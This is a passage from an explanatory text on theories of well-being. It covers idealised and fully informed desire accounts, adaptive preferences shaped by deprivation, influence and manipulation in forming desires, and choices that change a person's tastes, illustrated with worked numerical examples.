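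Besides correcting preferences for missing information, Harsanyi discounted compulsions, such as a neurotic's need to wash his hands again and again. He also excluded sadism, envy and malice from the calculation of social utility, even if a fully informed person would still have them.

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires in 1979. A person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moment, and her rational desires are the ones that survive. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy. Suppose someone dislikes a new colleague because his accent reminds her of a cruel teacher. She already knows they are different people, but dwelling on the differences might make the dislike fade. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* considers a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but finds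 60 too far away to worry about. Brandt's therapy would make this knowledge affect what she wants, without giving her any new information.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton asks what Lonnie would want his actual self to want if he had full and vivid knowledge of his situation and made no errors of reasoning. The informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want water.

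Lewis defined valuing as desiring to desire. He held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which he took to be the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that this requires accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Someone choosing between two jobs has to imagine the working days correctly, but she doesn't need to know who built the offices.

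| Proposal | What changes in the person | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | knowledge, reasoning and state of mind | what she would then prefer |
| Brandt | how often and how vividly she thinks about the facts | the desires that survive |
| Railton | knowledge, vividness and reasoning | what she would then want her actual self to want |
| Lewis | imagination | what she would then desire to desire |

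### Asking for advice

Railton's version differs from Harsanyi's because an informed person may want things that would be useless to her uninformed self. Heathwood takes an example from the philosopher James Griffin, who has not acquired a taste for caviar. If Griffin fully appreciated what caviar can taste like, he might want some. But giving him caviar now would do him no good, because he would not enjoy it. A theory that counts what the informed Griffin wants for himself would wrongly treat the caviar as good for the actual Griffin. If we instead ask what the informed Griffin would want the actual Griffin to have, the answer can be something other than caviar.

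Asking what a fully informed person would advise also explains why information can be good for people. A fully informed Ana would have no use for a leaflet about giving up smoking, since she would already know everything in it, but she could still want the actual Ana to read it.

But the adviser may not be kind. Heathwood suggests that the informed Griffin might find his actual self's ignorance pathetic and want him to have the caviar anyway. Requiring the adviser to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent adviser is one who wants what is good for Griffin, and what is good for Griffin is what the theory is trying to define.

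Shemmer (2011) argues for another limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*. An informed self cannot want the actual person to have a desire that would be irrational for her, and whether a desire is rational depends on how she could come to have it. Suppose the informed Ana knows that she would love being a sculptor, but nothing she could reliably tell the actual Ana would give her a reason to want to be one. On Shemmer's argument, the informed Ana could not reasonably want the actual Ana to have that desire, however happy sculpture would make her. Railton's defenders could ask what the informed Ana would want the actual Ana to *get*, rather than to want. That would weaken the connection between what is good for Ana and what she could find attractive, which was a large part of the theory's appeal.

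### Whether anyone could be fully informed

All these proposals assume that a person could take in the information. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. The core of the objection, which Connie Rosati and Don Loeb also pressed, is an argument about experience:

1. To compare two lives with full information, a person must know what each would be like for her to live.
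2. Some experiences are possible only for someone who has not had certain others.
3. So nobody can have full information about all the lives open to her.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already experienced many possible first kisses cannot experience another as she would if she had never been kissed. Reading a description would not tell her what it was like. Erasing her memory between kisses would make each one fresh, but she would have to remember them all together to compare them, and she might then feel differently about each one than she did at the time.

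Rosati's version concerns personality. A month alone may feel peaceful to a contemplative person and like punishment to a restless one. To appreciate both kinds of life, the informed Ana would need some of the traits of each, but she cannot be fully contemplative and fully restless at once. Her mixture of traits will affect which life she prefers, and it may make her so unlike the actual Ana that it is hard to see why Ana should accept her verdict.

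David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that the same facts can have different effects in different media. Ana could learn that smoking damages the lungs from a table of death rates, a surgeon's description or a film of an operation. If the film would put her off smoking and the table wouldn't, what she would want "when confronted with the facts" is undefined until someone chooses a medium. Brandt asks for the most vivid one. But a vivid film of an appendix operation might put someone off a procedure he needs, so vividness does not always improve a desire.

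Full information could also be unbearable. If Ana vividly grasped all the suffering in the world, she might become too depressed to care about coffee, her brother or anything else. On a theory that counts what the informed Ana wants for herself, coffee would then do the actual Ana no good, which is absurd. An informed adviser could want the actual Ana to enjoy her coffee without that knowledge. But a deeply depressed adviser might not want anything for anybody, and if the theorist stipulates that the adviser stays cheerful, the theorist has started choosing her attitudes for her.

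These objections matter much less when the relevant facts are few. The man with the allergy needs to know one thing about cherries, and learning it will not make him a different person. The objections are most serious when people compare whole lives, which is also when information about the options is hardest to get.

### The same facts in a different order

Even someone who could take in all the facts would have to do so in some order. Suppose Ana is deciding whether to give up cigarettes or smoke only on evenings with friends. She has two true reports to read. In one, a nurse describes a lung disease ward. In the other, a woman describes thirty years of friendships that all began over a cigarette.

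A positive score means that Ana prefers to give up smoking completely, and a negative score means that she prefers the occasional cigarette. Her score starts at 0. Each report moves it 4 points in the direction the report supports, or only 1 point if she already leans the other way.

| | After the first report | After the second | After rereading both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's report first | +4 | 4 − 1 = +3 | +6 |
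| Friend's report first | −4 | −4 + 1 = −3 | −6 |

The two preferences are settled and opposite. Rereading the reports, in any order, does not bring the two rows closer together. Ana goes from +3 to +6 whether she adds 4 first or subtracts 1 first.

Ana fully believes both reports, whichever she reads first. If she reads the nurse's report first, she thinks about the patients when she reads about the friendships, and is sorry that people suffered so much for their friendships. If she reads about the friendships first, she sees the patients as people who took a risk for something worth having.

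The two reports affect how much Ana cares about health and company. If her fully informed preferences determine how much each is worth to her, there is no correct answer beforehand that could show she is biased when the second report moves her less than the first. She would be biased if the reports were evidence about an independent fact, such as her chance of getting lung disease, because reading the same evidence in a different order should not change her estimate of that.

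Suppose that the better option for Ana is the one she would prefer when fully informed, that both orders leave her fully informed, and that nothing in the idea of full information favours either order. Then neither option is better for her. She is not indifferent at the end of either row, so the options are not equally good either, and the theory does not rank them.

A theorist could choose the order that leads Ana to the healthier option, but he would then be relying on a view of what is good for her that did not come from her preferences. He could let Ana choose the order instead, but she may have no preference, and any she does have could depend on what she has already read.

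### Who chooses the idealisation

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has some sympathy for idealised values, but doubts that they can provide an authoritative standard. He imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists without containing any falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now thinks the novel would brainwash him, but if he read it, he would think he had discovered a better way to live. What he "really" values therefore depends heavily on whether the fully informed version of him has read the book.

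The difficulty would disappear if people stored their values separately from everything else. Carlsmith contrasts us with an imaginary robot whose program contains the instruction to maximise paperclips. We could make the robot cleverer and better informed without changing that instruction, but we could also read its values directly from the program, so we would not need an idealisation to find them. Human values are mixed up with beliefs, habits and moods, so a process that changes those may change the values too.

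Carlsmith considers three ways to pick out the right process, one of which is to look for a process that is best whatever the person thinks of it. Full information is the most promising candidate, but facts alone do not show whether a person should trust the judgments she makes when calm over those she makes when passionate, or how far she should revise her intuitions to fit a simple principle.

Another option is to use the process that the person herself endorses. But she may be torn between several processes, just as she was torn between her desires. Her views about reflection would also become infallible, since they would determine which of her other attitudes survive and could not themselves be revised in light of those attitudes. In practice, people do reconsider their views about reflection. If Ana learned that her favourite way of reflecting would make her stop loving her brother,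 she could take that as a reason to distrust it.

The last option is to use the idealisation process that she would endorse after being idealised. This is circular unless we already know which process to use. Requiring only that a process be approved by the person it produces is too weak a test, because a successfully brainwashed person would approve of the brainwashing too.

### Replies to the problem of several answers

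A modest reply is to idealise people less. The philosopher Bernard Williams required only that a person's reasons not depend on false beliefs, such as the belief that a glass of petrol contains gin. David Gauthier's considered preferences also require less than full information. Carlsmith sometimes consults an imaginary ghost of himself that can travel anywhere and watch the consequences of his choices, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it partly because he can still recognise it.

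Partial idealisation keeps the adviser familiar, but a little more information does not always bring a person closer to what she would want if fully informed. If Ana learns how miserable the first weeks without nicotine are but not how she will feel later, she may give up on quitting. A theorist who stops at some level of information therefore has to explain why that level is enough. Carlsmith finds that when he imagines copies of himself checking his reasoning for a thousand years, he can still ask why they should not take longer.

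Another reply is that one option is better for Ana than another if and only if every acceptable idealisation of her ranks it higher.

| | Top | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's report first | give up | occasional cigarette | a packet a day |
| Friend's report first | occasional cigarette | give up | a packet a day |

Giving up and smoking occasionally both rank above a packet a day, and neither ranks above the other. This resembles Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of Joe's snacks, but here the shared ranking is always transitive. If every idealised Ana ranks A above B and B above C, each also ranks A above C, because her own ranking is transitive.

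The shared ranking depends on which idealisations are acceptable. Adding one can remove comparisons from the ranking but never add any. If we admit a version of Ana who has read something that made her love smoking above everything else, the versions no longer agree even that a packet a day is the worst option. The theorist needs a reason to exclude this version beyond the claim that she likes the wrong things.

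A theorist may also accept that some comparisons have no answer. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how few hairs a bald man must have, and similarly some lives may be worse for Ana even though others cannot be ranked. Carlsmith notes that few of his plausible idealised selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. Accepting unanswerable comparisons seems the most reasonable attitude to Ana's two reports, but an adviser who looks for her idealised preference may then find none where she most wants help.

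### Why idealise at all

David Enoch raised a more basic objection in *Why Idealize?* (2005). Someone who wants to know the time has good reason to charge his watch's batteries, because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, a flat battery would not matter. Enoch argues that because subjectivists about well-being believe a person's desires make things good for her, they have no reason to improve those desires first. If they do so only to avoid implausible results, they are adjusting the theory to fit a view about what is good that they got from somewhere else.

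Sobel replies that the facts idealisers are trying to get right are about what the options are like, not about which is better. He compares their method to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her clear her palate between flavours, makes sure that she is equally hungry each time and varies the order. He can do this without knowing which flavour she ought to prefer. Sobel adds that a desire formed in ignorance is, in a sense, not for the thing itself. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it.

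This is a good reason to give people accurate information about their options. It doesn't support every kind of idealisation, since a person can understand an option accurately without being calm or kind, or knowing everything about the world. It also doesn't help Ana choose between her two reports. Varying the order works for ice cream because the experimenter can usually stop one taste from affecting the next, but what Ana reads first changes what she cares about.

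It is also unclear whose desires count in the ice cream test, because the taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy and may only be learning how to get it. Donald Hubin holds that only people's actual desires for things in themselves count, and that information just helps people satisfy them. Enoch replies that Hubin, too, must explain why only some desires count.

Another defence appeals to ordinary practice. When people are unsure whether something would be good for them, they try to imagine it more fully, and Lewis took this as support for his theory. Enoch thinks the practice shows only that people assume there are independent facts about value to discover. But he concedes that his argument does not defeat someone who rejects this assumption but proposes to keep the practice. Enoch continued the dispute with Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The philosopher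 Dale Dorsey argues that subjectivism itself requires idealisation, though not of the kind most subjectivists propose.

Heathwood shows that the cherry pie case does not require idealisation. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man, because he wants it, but it will frustrate many of his other desires, such as his desires to avoid feeling sick and to go on a hike, so he is better off without it overall. This explanation does not depend on what he would want if he knew of his allergy, and he might still crave the pie if he did. Things a person has never wanted are harder cases for this view. Sobel imagines someone with no desire for pineapple who would love it if she tried it. A defender of actual desires can say that once she tastes it she will want the taste to continue, and that the pineapple is good for her because it satisfies that desire.

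Carlsmith concludes instead that people do not have to obey their idealised selves. A friend of his was distressed to think that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that what the friend would want under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can decide how to respond to it. Similarly, Ana could learn that she would smoke at parties after reading everything, and still decide not to. She would be treating her informed self as an adviser she can ignore, and she would have to make that decision using her current desires.

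## Desires shaped by hardship and persuasion

The people around Ana shaped the current desires that she would use to make that decision. She took up smoking to fit in with a school friend, and she likes coffee because her parents drank it. Some philosophers propose that a preference should count only if the person formed it in the right way. On this view, a preference can be coherent, well informed and endorsed by its holder and still be a poor guide to her good. The proposal applies most obviously to people who have stopped wanting what they cannot get, and to people who want something because someone persuaded them to.

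### Sour grapes

In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, Jon Elster (1982) asks whether the fox would lose anything if somebody kept the grapes from him. By his own preferences he wouldn't, since he no longer wants them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his preferences hardly justify keeping them from him.

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to what is available. Elster uses the term more narrowly, for adjustments that happen without the person noticing. Wanting many things one cannot have is painful, and something like a drive relieves the pain by changing the desire. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which a person sees that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately acts on a second-order desire to change what she wants, as the Stoics recommended.

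Suppose a man fails to get a promotion. If he tells himself that his bosses fear his ability, that is wishful thinking, because he has changed his view of the facts. If he comes to feel that the top job isn't worth having, that is sour grapes. He might instead rearrange his life to enjoy the free time his present job allows, which is character planning.

Adaptation also differs from learning. A farm labourer who moves to the city may come to prefer it. If he would soon prefer the countryside again after moving back, he had probably just got used to the city. If he would still prefer the city, he had probably learned something by living there. Elster admits that this test is imperfect, since an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that produced it.

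### Measuring the loss

Suppose Leela, who is 13, would rather go to school than work at home, and then the only nearby school closes. The table shows how much she values each option, assuming for now that we can compare her scores from different times.

| | School | Home | What she gets | Shortfall from her first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While the school is open | 10 | 6 | school (10) | 0 |
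| Just after it closes | 10 | 6 | home (6) | 4 |
| Later, after sour grapes | 4 | 6 | home (6) | 0 |
| Later, after character planning | 10 | 10 | home (10) | 0 |

An official who measures satisfaction by whether people have what they most want would record a loss when the school closes, but the loss would disappear once Leela's preferences adjust. If she adjusts by sour grapes, he would also see no benefit to her in reopening the school, because she now ranks attending it below staying at home.

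The fourth column still shows that sour grapes leave Leela with 6 instead of 10. Elster makes this point in favour of character planning, which raises the value of what a person has instead of lowering the value of what she lacks. But a utility function built from Leela's choices cannot show the fall from 10 to 6, because whoever constructs it sets its zero and unit arbitrarily each time. It shows only that she had her first choice before and has it again now.

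Elster tentatively suggests a test for telling the last two rows apart. When the available options change, a preference may become indifference, or indifference a preference, but a strict preference should not reverse. Leela's sour grapes fail this test, while her character planning passes because she ends up indifferent between the two options. But learning can also reverse a preference. If Leela discovered at home that she loved carpentry, she would fail the test without having deceived herself.

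In *Sour grapes and character planning*, the philosopher Luc Bovens argues that character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes do not. Leela might say that school is a waste of time while still thinking it important for her brother to go and envying a cousin who can read. An observer could notice this inconsistency without knowing that the school had closed. Elster thinks that present preferences do not always reveal adaptation, and concludes that "ethics needs history".

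Von Weizsäcker regards adaptive preferences as good news for welfare economics. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), he proves that, under some technical conditions, welfare economics is possible with changing preferences if and only if they are adaptive, by which he means roughly that people become attached to what they have. Elster describes an earlier example of von Weizsäcker's in which a man has the opposite tendency and always wants more of whatever he has least of. The man starts with 4 loaves of bread and 12 bottles of wine. He swaps these for 6 loaves and 4 bottles, then for 2 loaves and 6 bottles, then for 3 loaves and 2 bottles. Each swap seems to him an improvement, but he ends up with less of both than he started with.

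This cannot happen to people who become attached to what they have, so an economist can rank their situations by which ones they could reach through a series of changes they would welcome. This method cannot rank Leela's two options, because no such series connects them. She did not welcome the closing of the school, and once she has adapted she would not welcome going back.

### Contentment in hard conditions

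Amartya Sen worried that very deprived people learn to take pleasure in small things and to want only what seems possible, so that a measure based on satisfaction would understate how badly off they are. He cites a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, a particularly deprived group. Sen also compared Indian states. People in Kerala lived longest and reported the most illness, while people in Bihar had much shorter lives and reported the least.

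These figures are good evidence against relying on people's reports of their own health, but weaker evidence that hardship changes what people want. A widow who says she is well may want good health as much as anyone, but think that her aches are normal for a woman of her age, or that complaining would be improper. Sen's own explanation of the difference between the states is that people with more schooling and better medical care learn to recognise illness. In Elster's terms, that is a difference in how people see their situation, not in how they rank the alternatives. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* points out, Elster's sour grapes are only one form of adaptation.

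The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives examples that concern desire more directly. She talked with severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma did not protest, because she thought nothing would change.

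Baber (2017) replies in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that these women may have lacked a desire without lacking a preference. Here "desire" means something felt, such as a craving, and a preference is a disposition to choose. Jayamma ranks a better job first, her present job without resentment second, and her present job with resentment last. She cannot get a better job, so she does as well as she can by not dwelling on that, but she would take one at once if somebody offered it. The fox also preferred the grapes all along, since he would jump if they came within reach.

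On this account, utilitarians have no reason to leave Jayamma at the kiln, since a better job would satisfy a preference she already has. Baber makes the same point about dieting. A dieter who has stopped craving cheese is better off than one who still craves it, but would be even better off with a cheese that wasn't fattening.

Baber counts only what a person would choose after deliberating with all the relevant information. This preference is idealised, but it is fairly safe to infer in these cases, because it doesn't take much information to prefer clean water to dirty water. Leela's preference is harder to infer. If the school reopened and she went back the next morning, Baber would be right that she had wanted to go all along. If she understood what the school offered and still stayed at home, her ranking would have changed. Baber accepts that this happens, but doubts that it is common.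 Nussbaum's examples cannot show how common it is, because the programme in Andhra Pradesh both told women what they could ask for and encouraged them to want it, and nobody seems to have offered Jayamma another job.

### Reasonable adaptation

Even a real change of preference may be sensible. Suppose a runner injures her knee, takes up gardening and comes to prefer it to running. She wouldn't have changed if her knee had healed, but it would be strange to say that her love of gardening doesn't count. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, including some that other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes. He separates the good ones from the bad by how the person herself appraises them. The gardener can admit why she took up gardening and still approve of preferring it, whereas the fox would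 find it hard to go on thinking the grapes are sour once he admitted why he thinks so.

This test lets the person who has adapted judge her own preferences, which is attractive, but hardship can affect what she approves of as well as what she wants. If everyone around Leela believes that girls belong at home, she may come to believe it too, and approve of her own preference for being there. Bruckner's test would then count her preference, just as it counts the gardener's.

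In *Adaptation and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader shares Nussbaum's concern about deprived people but warns against assuming that their judgement is faulty. For example, a woman who serves her husband and sons first and eats what is left might be keeping the goodwill of relatives whose support she needs, and would eat more if that were safe. A development worker who concluded that she doesn't value her own health might offer her nutrition advice, which would do little for her, when an income of her own might do a lot. Khader adds that people who have adapted in one part of life usually judge well in others, so outsiders should work out with them what needs to change.

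Khader still thinks that some adaptive preferences call for a response. These are preferences that are inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that the person formed in conditions unfavourable to it, and that we would expect them to change in better conditions. The first requirement matters most. The gardener formed her preference because of a misfortune and might change it if her knee healed, but it doesn't meet Khader's definition because nothing about gardening is bad for her. An official who applies the definition therefore needs a view about what flourishing involves, and he cannot get it from the preferences he is assessing.

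Dale Dorsey goes further in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2017). He argues that a preference has the same weight whether or not it is adaptive. A second gardener might never have cared for running but have the same beliefs about gardening as the first, the same enthusiasm for it and the same approval of her preference. It is hard to see why satisfying that preference should benefit her more than it benefits the first gardener. If something is wrong with a deprived person's preference, we should be able to find another fault in it, such as a false belief or a conflict with what she values.

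Dorsey seems to be right about the gardeners. His argument is harder to accept in Leela's case if she has no false beliefs and approves of staying at home, because it then gives her preference full weight. But we could still object to closing the school, because other girls want to attend and a government can owe children an education whether or not they ask for one. People who discount Leela's preference often seem to be trying to explain an injustice, and they may be able to do that without a theory of her preferences.

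### Wants that arrive with wealth

Elster's most ambitious example involves the opposite change, from contentment to dissatisfaction. He asks whether the Industrial Revolution was good for the British people if it raised their wants faster than their incomes. The numbers below illustrate one version of his case for a typical person.

| | Rural life | Industrial life | Richer industrial life |
|---|---|---|---|
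| With rural tastes | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| With industrial tastes | 3 | 6 | 12 |

A person living in the countryside has the life he likes best, and his satisfaction is 10. After industrialisation it is 6. He is frustrated because he wants to be richer, but he wouldn't go back, since he would now value rural life at only 3. If we look only at rankings, each life is better by the tastes of the people living it, so we cannot say which to recommend. If we add up satisfaction, rural life is better by 10 to 6.

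Elster rejects that verdict. He thinks the new wants freed people from preferences they had scaled down to fit their poverty, and that a large gain in autonomy can be worth a small loss of satisfaction. But he says he cannot define an autonomous want, which makes the gain hard to weigh. He also concedes that some of the frustration may have come from excessive hopes. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. Perhaps these soldiers expected too much, or soldiers elsewhere had stopped wanting promotion because so few got it.

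The economist John Kenneth Galbraith was much less favourable to new wants in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that production in a rich country creates many of the wants it satisfies, partly through advertising and partly because people want what their neighbours have. This was his objection to economists' usual defence of higher production, that it satisfies people's wants. He imagined a man whom demons attack every morning with a passion for silk shirts one day and kitchenware the next. We might admire a factory for supplying the shirts, but not if it had also sent the demons that made him want them.

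Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this argument would count against almost everything people want. He thought people were probably born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learned their other wants from those around them. Nobody would want novels if nobody had written any, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek accepted that producers try to influence what people want, but denied that any one of them can determine it, because each competes with other producers and with everything else in a person's surroundings.

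Hayek is right that a want can matter even if it came from someone else. But Galbraith's complaint is reasonable when satisfying the want only undoes the harm of creating it. Suppose a man becomes worse off by 5 when he wants a silk shirt he does not have, and buying it only brings him back to 0. He would have been just as well off if nobody had mentioned silk shirts. By contrast, someone who comes to love novels usually gains more from reading them than relief from wanting one. How good a new want is for someone depends on what satisfying it adds to her life. Her willingness to pay does not show this, because the man would pay for the shirt too.

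Competition between producers isn't a full answer to Galbraith either. Two car companies' advertisements may cancel each other out, but both encourage people to want cars. Galbraith complained that public services such as schools and parks had no comparable advertising.

### Education and manipulation

Neither of them explains how teaching someone to want something differs from manipulating her into wanting it. A desire's origin alone does not distinguish the two. *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* argues that we cannot use innate tendencies to separate a child's own desires from those that adults teach her. It proposes that a desire is her own when she can exercise first-person authority over it, and many desires she learned from others meet this condition.

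Research on culture makes it even harder to find desires that other people have not shaped. Hoff and Stiglitz (2016), in *Striving for Balance in Economics*, distinguish the effects of a momentary frame, such as a cafeteria display, from lasting effects on what people want and how they see the world. They imagine Fred, whose honesty depends on the situation. He joins a bank where his colleagues see little wrong with deceiving clients. At first he is dishonest in only a few situations, but after years at the bank he is dishonest in many more and has become a different sort of person.

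One of their examples is India's practice of reserving some village leadership posts for women. Lori Beaman and colleagues (2012) studied 495 villages in West Bengal, where officials had chosen at random which posts to reserve. Parents generally had higher ambitions for their sons than for their daughters. In villages where women had led for two terms, this gap was 25% smaller, and the gap between boys' and girls' own ambitions was 32% smaller. Girls' job opportunities had not noticeably changed. The women leaders may have shown girls what was possible, or made them want more, or both. Few people would call this manipulation, although nobody had asked the girls whether they wanted new ambitions.

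One difference may be whether an influence would survive exposure. A teacher can tell her class that she is starting with easy poems so that they will come to enjoy difficult ones. A tobacco company would be less keen to announce that it was paying an actor to smoke. John Christman built a similar idea into a definition of autonomy in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991). On his account, a desire is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

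1. The person did not resist the way the desire was developing, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention to it.
2. This lack of resistance did not result from anything that prevents her from reflecting on herself.
3. Her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Suppose Ana learns that a tobacco company paid for the smoking in the old films she loves. She is angry, and would have resisted the films' influence if she had known. By Christman's test, her wish to keep craving cigarettes because smoking seems glamorous is not autonomous. Her wish to be healthy, which she got from her mother, passes because she doesn't mind where it came from. The test therefore gives us a way to choose between the two desires, which we can't rank by order because both are second-order.

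Christman originally asked whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire. This test works less well when she objects to the process but not to the desire. A pianist whose father bullied her into practising may think that no child should go through that, and would have resisted if she could, yet music may be what she loves most. Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the desire when she reflected on how she came to have it, and the pianist would not.

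Christman's account faces a different difficulty when the process that formed a desire also formed the standards the person uses to judge that process. Suppose a woman's parents taught her that a good wife obeys her husband. She later learns exactly how they did it and approves, because she thinks girls ought to learn obedience. Christman's second condition excludes her if her upbringing left her unable to question it. But she may be thoughtful, well read and used to defending her view against critics. Christman would then have to accept her desire to obey as autonomous, or say that nobody who reflected properly could approve of such an upbringing. The second answer depends as much on a view of obedience as on a view of reflection.

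Elster suggests another condition, at least for ruling out sour grapes. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free to do it or not, then necessity has not shaped her want. But suppose Leela's school reopens after seven years and, at 20, she is free to enrol but decides not to. By Elster's definition her preference is not adaptive, since it has persisted after the constraint was removed, yet she would probably not have it if the school had never closed.

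Historical tests also don't supply a replacement for the preferences they reject. If Leela's preference for home doesn't count, an adviser still needs some ranking of her options. He could use the one she had at 13, but she is no longer a child. He could ask what she would want now if the school had stayed open, but then she might be a doctor in Delhi with no interest in the choices she actually faces in the village.

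### Choosing a child's desires

Parents cannot avoid this problem by deferring to what a child already wants, because they help shape her desires. The philosopher Richard Arneson considers their situation in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006). He begins with Heathcliff and Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, whose passion for each other ruins several lives, including their own. Few parents would wish such a desire on a child, however deeply she felt it.

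Arneson uses questions about raising children to argue that some things are worth wanting for reasons that do not depend on anyone's desires, and that parents should try to instil desires for those things. If a person's good were simply the satisfaction of her desires, parents could easily give a child a good life by bringing her up to want things she was almost certain to get. Imagine a girl who wants above all to count the pebbles on a beach near her home and succeeds every day, while her sister wants to write good music and often fails. The first girl's desires are better satisfied, but most parents would think they had done better by the second.

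A historical test would not explain what is wrong with the pebble-counter's upbringing, because she might learn exactly what her parents did and thank them for it. Someone who thinks that only desires matter could reply that the composer has more desires and stronger ones, so even partial success gives her more satisfaction in total. That may be true of these two sisters, but we can imagine the pebble-counter caring just as intensely about pebbles. They could also say that parents should leave a child able to change her mind, since they don't know what will suit her. This is good advice, but it doesn't show what to teach her in the meantime.

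Even parents who agree with Arneson have to consider what a child is likely to get. If Leela's parents teach her to love learning in a village without a school, they may make her miserable. They could teach her to be content at home instead, but then they would be deliberately fitting her desires to her options, as sour grapes would otherwise do. The choice is harder because desires can also change what is available. The women in Andhra Pradesh started asking for clean water only after they had become dissatisfied.

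## Cultivated tastes and choices that change the chooser

Adults also make choices that will change what they want. Suppose Tom enjoys pop concerts and finds opera dull, but a friend promises that a year of lessons and performances would make him love it. Tom would rather go to a concert now, but after the year he would rather go to the opera. He can afford both and nobody is deceiving him, so an adviser could not dismiss either preference as sour grapes or the result of manipulation.

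### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill proposed a way to settle such questions in *Utilitarianism* (1861). If all or almost all the people who know two pleasures well decidedly prefer one, that one is more desirable. If they would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is also higher in quality. Where the judges disagree, the majority decides. By this test, Tom's opinion does not count because he has hardly listened to opera, but his friend, who knows both kinds of music, is qualified to judge.

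This works well when acquaintance only provides information, as it does for someone who has tasted both mangoes and pineapples. But a year of opera would also train Tom's ear, and might make the songs he now loves sound thin. He would then compare opera with pop music as a trained listener hears it, not as he hears it today. Sobel's example of the first kiss raised the same difficulty for fully informed preferences.

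The judges may also be unusual people. Suppose 100 people start the course, 70 get bored and leave within a month, and 27 of the remaining 30 come to prefer opera. Among those who know both kinds of music well, 90% prefer opera, but only 27% of those who tried the course do. Mill could reply that people who left within a month do not know opera well. That may be true, but then Tom cannot use the 90% figure to predict what would happen if he signed up.

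Mill knew that some people enjoy a higher pleasure and later abandon it. He thought they had usually lost the capacity for it, which he called "a very tender plant". That is plausible for someone too tired after work to read. But if every move from pop to opera is treated as gaining a capacity and every move back as losing one, no judge's preference could ever count against opera. Mill would need evidence of the loss besides the change in preference. A retired singer who can still tell a great performance from a good one, but prefers pop songs, should count as a competent judge.

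### Skill instead of taste

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, deny that Tom's tastes would change at all. They compare tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. On their account, Tom does not want opera tickets for their own sake. He wants music appreciation, which he produces from time and skill:

M = M(t, S).

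Here *t* is the time he spends listening and *S* is his skill, which grows with past listening. Stigler and Becker call this skill a form of "consumption capital". Suppose an hour of opera gives Tom 2 units of appreciation now and would give him 6 after a year. The time he needs for one unit would fall from 30 minutes to 10. Because appreciation would take less time, he would consume more of it, just as he might eat more apples if their price fell. His utility function, which ranks appreciation against everything else, would stay the same. Sitting through the dull early evenings could therefore be a worthwhile investment in skill.

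Harmful addictions work the other way, because past consumption makes later consumption less effective. Suppose Ana once got a unit of relief from each cigarette and now needs two for the same relief. The price of relief has doubled, so she might cut her daily relief from 10 units to 8, but she would then smoke 16 cigarettes instead of 10. Stigler and Becker explain growing heroin use this way. They add that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone stopped him from using the drug.

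If they are right, Mill's difficulty disappears. The beginner and the trained listener have the same tastes, so the trained listener can compare the two kinds of music for both.

Stigler and Becker admit that they cannot prove tastes are stable, and defend the assumption as useful. The assumption is convincing for Tom, because following a plot sung in Italian is a skill. It is much less convincing for the new vegetarian from an earlier section, who may be as good at enjoying steak as she was before. An economist could treat her guilt about eating steak as a rise in its price, but that only renames her changed view of animals.

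### Choosing a worldview

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, let people's standards change, and let people choose the change. A worldview in their theory is a way of judging one's experiences. Someone who is thinking of adopting a new worldview considers what she would do if she had it, and evaluates that activity by both her new standards and her present ones. If *w* is the weight on the present worldview, the activity is worth

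(1 − w) × value under the new worldview + w × value under the present worldview.

Bernheim and colleagues call a person with a low *w* flexible. Tom's values might be as follows.

| | Tom now | Tom after a year of opera |
|---|---|---|
| Opera | 2 | 9 |
| Pop concerts | 5 | 3 |

If *w* is the weight on his present self, becoming an opera lover is worth 9(1 − *w*) + 2*w* = 9 − 7*w* to him, and not changing is worth 5. He should therefore change if *w* is below 4/7. With a weight of 0.5, changing is worth 5.5 and he takes the course. With a weight of 0.7, it is worth 4.1 and he declines.

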